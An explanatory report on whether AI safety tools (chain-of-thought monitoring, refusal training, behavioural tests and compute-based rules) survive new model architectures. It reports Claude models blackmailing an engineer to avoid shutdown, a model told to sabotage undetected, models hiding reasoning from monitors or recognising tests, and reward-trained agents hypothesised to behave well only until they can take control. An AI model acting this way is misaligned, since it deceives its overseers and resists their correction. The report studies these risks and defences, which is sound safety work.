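GPT-6 Astra is the most prominent case of a model becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that it was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models. In most tests, this was because Astra's chains of thought were shorter, were more often empty or nearly empty, and often left out the evidence a monitor needed. Much of the gap between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, disappeared when comparing chains of thought of the same length, especially longer ones. The gap remained in two tests because Astra gave seemingly independent reasons for answers that a change in the prompt had influenced.

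Astra's system card cites evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute which suggest that, when not allowed to reason in text, Astra can complete tasks about ten times as long as earlier models could. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person.

Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. One test measures how often models follow rules about the chain of thought's style or content, such as using only lowercase letters. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rules in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. Earlier OpenAI research found that models had little of this ability and that it declined with further training after pretraining, but in Astra it grew during reinforcement learning. On one trivia question, Astra followed an instruction to fill its chain of thought with a description of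 a sunlit desk and still answered correctly.

Monitoring still works. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so a task that requires long reasoning should still leave a readable trace. Astra's actions, viewed without its reasoning, were easier to interpret than its predecessor's. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage undetected, a specialised monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught nearly every successful attempt, though OpenAI's regular monitoring system sometimes gave such cases too low a priority.

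### Whether architecture caused the decline

After The Information reported that Astra uses looping, some safety researchers blamed the architecture without waiting for confirmation. Kahn paraphrases OpenAI researchers as saying that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning readable, which comes close to confirming the report, but OpenAI has not published the architecture.

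OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also expects monitoring to get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", according to the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but it does not rule them out as a cause of the model's shorter reasoning.

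Sheffield and colleagues think added depth could have contributed significantly. OpenAI's previous models may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor and still fit Pachocki's statement. The forum post cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, which would take about 2.4 times as many layers (1.3^3.3). By this estimate, added depth could account for the whole change. But the researchers who made it are not very confident in it, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

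Raschka points out that making an ordinary model larger would have the same effect as looping, since a larger model also does more work before each token and may need to write less. Two correlations also support an explanation based on capability. According to the system card, Astra's greater control over its chain of thought went along with a greater ability to work without one. Wang and colleagues also cite results from MonitorBench, the set of tests they used, in which more capable models tended to be less monitorable. Neither correlation rules out the architecture as a cause, since looping could be part of what made Astra more capable.

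The problem also extends beyond Astra. Engels and colleagues point out that hidden reasoning grows with model size, even in models that still write one token at a time. They cite studies in which recent leading models increasingly combined several facts before writing anything and completed longer tasks without a chain of thought.

### Which is the larger threat

Greater capability is the larger threat to readability for now. It is already making models that still write in ordinary language harder to monitor, and it would continue to do so even if every developer kept the standard transformer. Developers may be able to slow the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes further training that substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it and improved it in others. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found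 that models trained to write shorter reasoning mostly stayed monitorable, with the largest losses where the text shrank most.

Better pretraining lets a model skip some of its written steps, but a future architecture could remove the need to write any. It would do this through latent reasoning, in which the model passes on its internal numbers directly, and developers cannot restore text that a model never produces. It is uncertain whether leading developers will switch to this method. Engels and colleagues note that a single token discards most of what a model has computed, which is a reason to switch. But pretraining makes models very good at reasoning in words, and finding something better would probably take a lot more training.

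Moderate looping falls between these cases. Ryan Greenblatt worries that OpenAI may be using few loops now but could easily increase the number. Published models give little evidence so far that adding loops would be worthwhile. According to the forum post, the largest known looped model, with 20 billion parameters, uses two loops, while an earlier one with 3.5 billion parameters averaged 32 in training. Grau García and colleagues' small model also did worse with six or eight loops than with two or three.

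A system that had not learned from human text would depart further from readable reasoning. It might have no chain of thought, or it might develop symbols that people would have to decipher from scratch. If the brain-like system that Steven Byrnes expects learned mainly from its own experience, monitors would lose both the written steps and the shared language needed to read them.

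## Whether safety training, tests and rules carry over

Monitoring and interpretability help people notice bad behaviour, but developers rely mainly on training to prevent it. Most of that training starts from a model that can already process language, and some of it works best if the model generates text from left to right. Behavioural tests and legal rules depend less on how a system works, but a new approach could weaken them too.

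### What safety training starts from

In preference training, people or another AI model compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. A common version assumes that

chance that a judge prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 points more than B, a judge should prefer A about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, often with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

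Some developers also train on written principles. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude. It uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude, having learned from human text, to reason with human concepts. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on documents about such principles can change what it learns from later examples. Two models trained on identical alignment examples could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different documents.

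Both methods need a model that can already produce reasonable answers. Steven Byrnes, who expects a brain-like system to replace language models, illustrates this in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) with partly invented figures for a hard mathematical proof. A network with random weights would have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing the proof. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, preference training to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems to 30%. The chance doubles about 164 times in total, and about 156 of those doublings come from pretraining, so later training mostly selects from what the model can already do. A robot controller that had never learned language could not use a written constitution, and preference training could only choose among the movements it already made.

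### Refusals and the order of writing

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this training mostly changes the first few words of a reply. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to language models' tendency to continue a reply as it began. After "Sorry, I cannot", even a model without safety training will probably go on refusing, so it learns little from the rest of a training refusal.

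This is because, in ordinary training, the push on the correct token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is 0.99 if the first word of a refusal has a probability of 1%, but only 0.05 if a later word has a probability of 95%.

Lyu and colleagues prove a more general version. If the model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, training can change its predictions for those tokens at a rate below C · √(2ε), where C limits how strongly the weights affect the scores. Reducing ε from 0.02 to 0.0002 lowers this bound from 0.2C to 0.02C. But when the team measured two Llama models on 256 harmful requests, the later tokens had probabilities of around 0.5, which is too low for the bound to restrict anything. The theorem therefore explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

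The same tendency makes refusals fragile. If harmful text gets into the middle of a reply, the model may continue it, even after a long refusal. Lyu and colleagues trained models to resume refusing at such points, which made them more robust.

Text diffusion models can fill in a reply in any order, so harmful text can first appear anywhere in it, and a refusal in the opening words protects them less than it protects models that write from left to right. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, compared safety-trained versions of the diffusion model LLaDA with a version without safety training on 150 harmful prompts. The versions differed strongly in the first few steps, but the difference soon faded, whether the model wrote from left to right, in random order or by filling in the most certain words first. Shallow safety training is therefore not limited to left-to-right writing.

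Jeung and colleagues' method, A2D, trains the model to stop wherever harmful text appears. It hides a random selection of tokens in a harmful reply and trains the model to fill each gap with an end-of-text marker. With safe replies, the model learns to restore the hidden tokens as usual. The share of hidden tokens varies from almost none to all, so the model learns to stop both early and late.

The team used 30,000 examples to apply A2D to three models that already had some safety training. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over five kinds of test, most of them deliberate attacks.

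| Additional training | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 58.4% | 40.2% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 51.5% | 49.6% | 36.4% |
| Preference training adapted to diffusion | 21.6% | 48.6% | 22.7% |
| A2D | 6.8% | 9.1% | 2.8% |

A2D cut the success rate of an attack designed for diffusion models from over 80% to 1.3% for LLaDA and to zero for Dream. General ability, mathematics and programming changed little, and the A2D models refused none of the harmless requests in a test for excessive caution. Using the probability of the end-of-text marker as a warning signal also let the models stop up to 19.3 times sooner on harmful prompts.

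The models tested have about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and new attacks may work better than the ones the team tried. Still, researchers found a much better defence in the same year the models appeared. Preference training also carried over, though unevenly. Models that write block by block, such as DiffusionGemma, may keep more of the protection an early refusal gives.

### How far training carries over within one architecture

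Safety training can fail to carry over even when the architecture stays the same. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the models' safety training consisted of conversations without tools. That was enough for chatbots, but it did not prepare the models to work as agents that read emails and act on their own.

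The team tried several kinds of additional training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas:

| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
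| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as the best direct training and used a 28th of the data, although the advice looked much less like the test. It also improved the model's behaviour in a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Training on a test can therefore make it less useful as a warning without fixing the underlying problem.

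Much of this generalisation depended on human text. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training does not cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. A system that did not learn from stories would not have picked up the bad examples, but developers could not have corrected it with better ones.

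Anthropic's researchers still find transfer unreliable. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods generalise much better than others and had no systematic evidence on how the methods scale.

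Redoing safety training may be easier than making it transfer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. If another kind of language model replaced the transformer, such agents might adapt the existing methods quickly. They would be less useful for a system that the existing tests for deception did not fit, because they work by improving a test score.

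### Agents built by reward

Byrnes thinks that a system that learned mainly from reward would lack the main source of good behaviour in language models. In pretraining, a model directly copies what people write, along with much of the kindness and respect for norms behind it. He estimates that imitation accounts for 99% of why a current language model does something competent.

People do not learn this way, and Byrnes expects that brain-like AI won't either. In his example, someone who watches a man queue for ice cream learns that the queue leads to ice cream, but joins it only if they already want some. Most people also care how the man feels and whether they fit in, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. An agent without such drives could understand people very well and still treat them as obstacles or tools.

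Developers would therefore have to put the right motives into the reward function, the program that decides which outcomes count as good. Byrnes gives the example of a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game forever to avoid losing. A reward for behaving well has a similar flaw if it depends on what the developer can observe, because an agent can also earn it by misbehaving without getting caught. Byrnes expects such an agent to learn to avoid getting caught, and to act kindly only until it has a chance to take control.

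Preference training would not easily solve this. With a language model, developers can keep the reward's influence weak because the model already has its abilities from pretraining. An agent that got its abilities from reward would need strong reinforcement to do anything useful, which would also amplify the effect of any mistake in the reward. The agent would also keep learning after release, so it could pass its safety tests and later develop different aims. Byrnes doubts that a weaker AI could supervise it. If the agent had spent six months building a company, the supervisor could not judge one of its decisions without learning most of what the agent had learned.

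One objection is that imitation has a mixed record. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude's tendency to blackmail came largely from human text, and further training reduced it. They also found that these benefits lasted through reinforcement learning, whereas Byrnes expects reinforcement learning for competence to erode good behaviour. But their training tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, so this did not directly test his claim. Ryan Greenblatt's objection to Byrnes's account of takeoff applies here too, since developers could combine human data with trial and error and keep some of what imitation provides.

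Byrnes sees some reason for hope, because developers would write the reward function, whereas evolution could influence human behaviour only indirectly, through inborn drives. He guesses that the human genome builds compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. If so, a workable reward function exists, though nobody yet knows how to write it. Some of the worry also applies to language models. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models were fairly well aligned, but that he remained very worried about later ones.

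### Planning under built-in objectives

Yann LeCun sees a change of paradigm as an opportunity to make AI safer. Slides by LeCun (2024) call for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", and in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* he says that language models rely on fine-tuning. His proposed system has six modules, as Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes. One of them assigns a cost to each outcome that the world model predicts. The system then chooses the actions with the lowest total cost:

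total cost = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T)

Here s₁ to s_T are the predicted states of the world, and the developer fixes part of C. Suppose a robot can fetch a cup quickly, at a cost of 2, or slowly, at a cost of 5. If the quick route passes too close to a person and the developer has set a cost of 1,000 for that, the robot will take the slow route. A language model has no comparable step for checking every plan against a fixed rule, so a developer has to hope that its training covers the situation.

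In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun applied this reasoning to recent security incidents involving AI agents. He said that they mainly exposed weak safeguards, which better architecture and safety engineering could fix (金融界, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制*, 2026). Forlini's (2026) interview with him is headlined *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

Byrnes shares many of LeCun's assumptions about future AI but thinks the cost module is an unsolved problem. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he points out that LeCun's 2022 proposal includes drives similar to hunger, pain and curiosity. A robot that wanted to keep its battery charged would have a reason to stop people from controlling its power supply. LeCun also proposed social drives, such as pleasure at seeing people happy,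 but gave few details.

Byrnes considers one way to build such a drive, in which people label videos by how happy the humans in them look and a network learns to predict the labels. The AI could then get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin. It might also find strange images that the network mistook for happy people. A planner makes such errors more dangerous because it searches for the plans that score best. If the network wrongly approved one plan in a million, testers who checked 1,000 random plans would have a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan. A planner that searched 10 million plans would almost certainly come across one and would choose it if it scored best.

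LeCun, quoted in *yann lecun on agi and ai safety*, replies that developers will refine the objectives gradually, as engineers did with cars and aircraft. He says that mistakes may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity, and that it is premature to call the problem unsolvable before anyone has a half-credible design. His argument depends on early mistakes being small enough to learn from. If Byrnes is right about how quickly a new system could become superintelligent, there might be little time for refinement.

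LeCun's proposal is most convincing for limits on things an engineer can measure, such as a robot's speed or its distance from a person. A fixed limit would apply to every plan, and nobody could override it by talking to the robot. But a rule against deceiving people needs a component that detects deception. If that component is a neural network trained on examples, it could fail in unfamiliar situations, just as a language model's safety training can.

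### Testing from the outside

Behavioural tests need only a system's inputs and outputs, so evaluators can give the same request to a transformer, a state-space model and a text diffusion model and compare the responses. This makes these tests among the easiest safety tools to move to a new architecture. A system without language would need different tests, such as tasks in a simulated house, and evaluators would have to decide in advance what would count as misbehaviour there.

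Passing many tests provides limited assurance. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, evaluators can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. At a million uses a day, that could still mean 3,000 failures daily. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the dilemmas Kutasov and colleagues tested, but they note that it might do so in situations they did not test.

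A system may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on how safety researchers can use models' internals, takes this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its first case study. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the system could pass all of them. Lindsey expects outside methods, which don't examine a model's internals, to become less reliable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten thinking than earlier Claude models. The Anthropic team is therefore working on monitors that read a model's activations, but these would need retraining for a new architecture, unlike outside tests.

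Tests of dangerous abilities can also underestimate a new system, because better software around a model can raise its scores a great deal, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. Evaluators have had years to learn how to get the best results from language models and would have no such experience with a new approach. A system that kept learning after release would also need repeated testing, because the version that passed would soon be out of date.

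### Rules based on training compute

Training compute is a convenient way for regulators to decide which models deserve close attention, because developers can estimate it before a model is finished. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine developers who break them.

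A more efficient method could produce an equally capable model below the threshold. Suppose a certain level of ability takes 10²⁶ operations with today's methods, ten times the threshold. A method 50 times as efficient would need only 2 × 10²⁴, a fifth of the threshold. Magic reported a similar saving over DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, which suggests that such a gain is possible even without a new paradigm. Byrnes estimates that training a brain-like system would take about 2 × 10²² operations, one 500th of the threshold.

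The leading companies would probably not stay below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations for long. They would use a better method to train stronger models with all the hardware they had, which would easily take them past it. The threshold would more often miss smaller developers who caught up with last year's best models. It would fail most seriously if Byrnes were right, because the first dangerous system might then come from a small training run.

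The definition of a general-purpose model could cause problems too. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model generally qualifies if it uses more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. Byrnes's system could fall below that figure, and a world model that produced only robot movements would not meet the second condition. But the test is only indicative, because the law itself defines these models by the range of tasks they can perform.

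The Act also counts the computing power developers use to improve a model before release. A system that learned mostly after release could therefore become much more capable while its official total barely changed.

The Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a model below the threshold based on evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users. But developers normally notify the Commission because a model has crossed the threshold, so officials might not learn about a small, unusually capable model until people were already using it.
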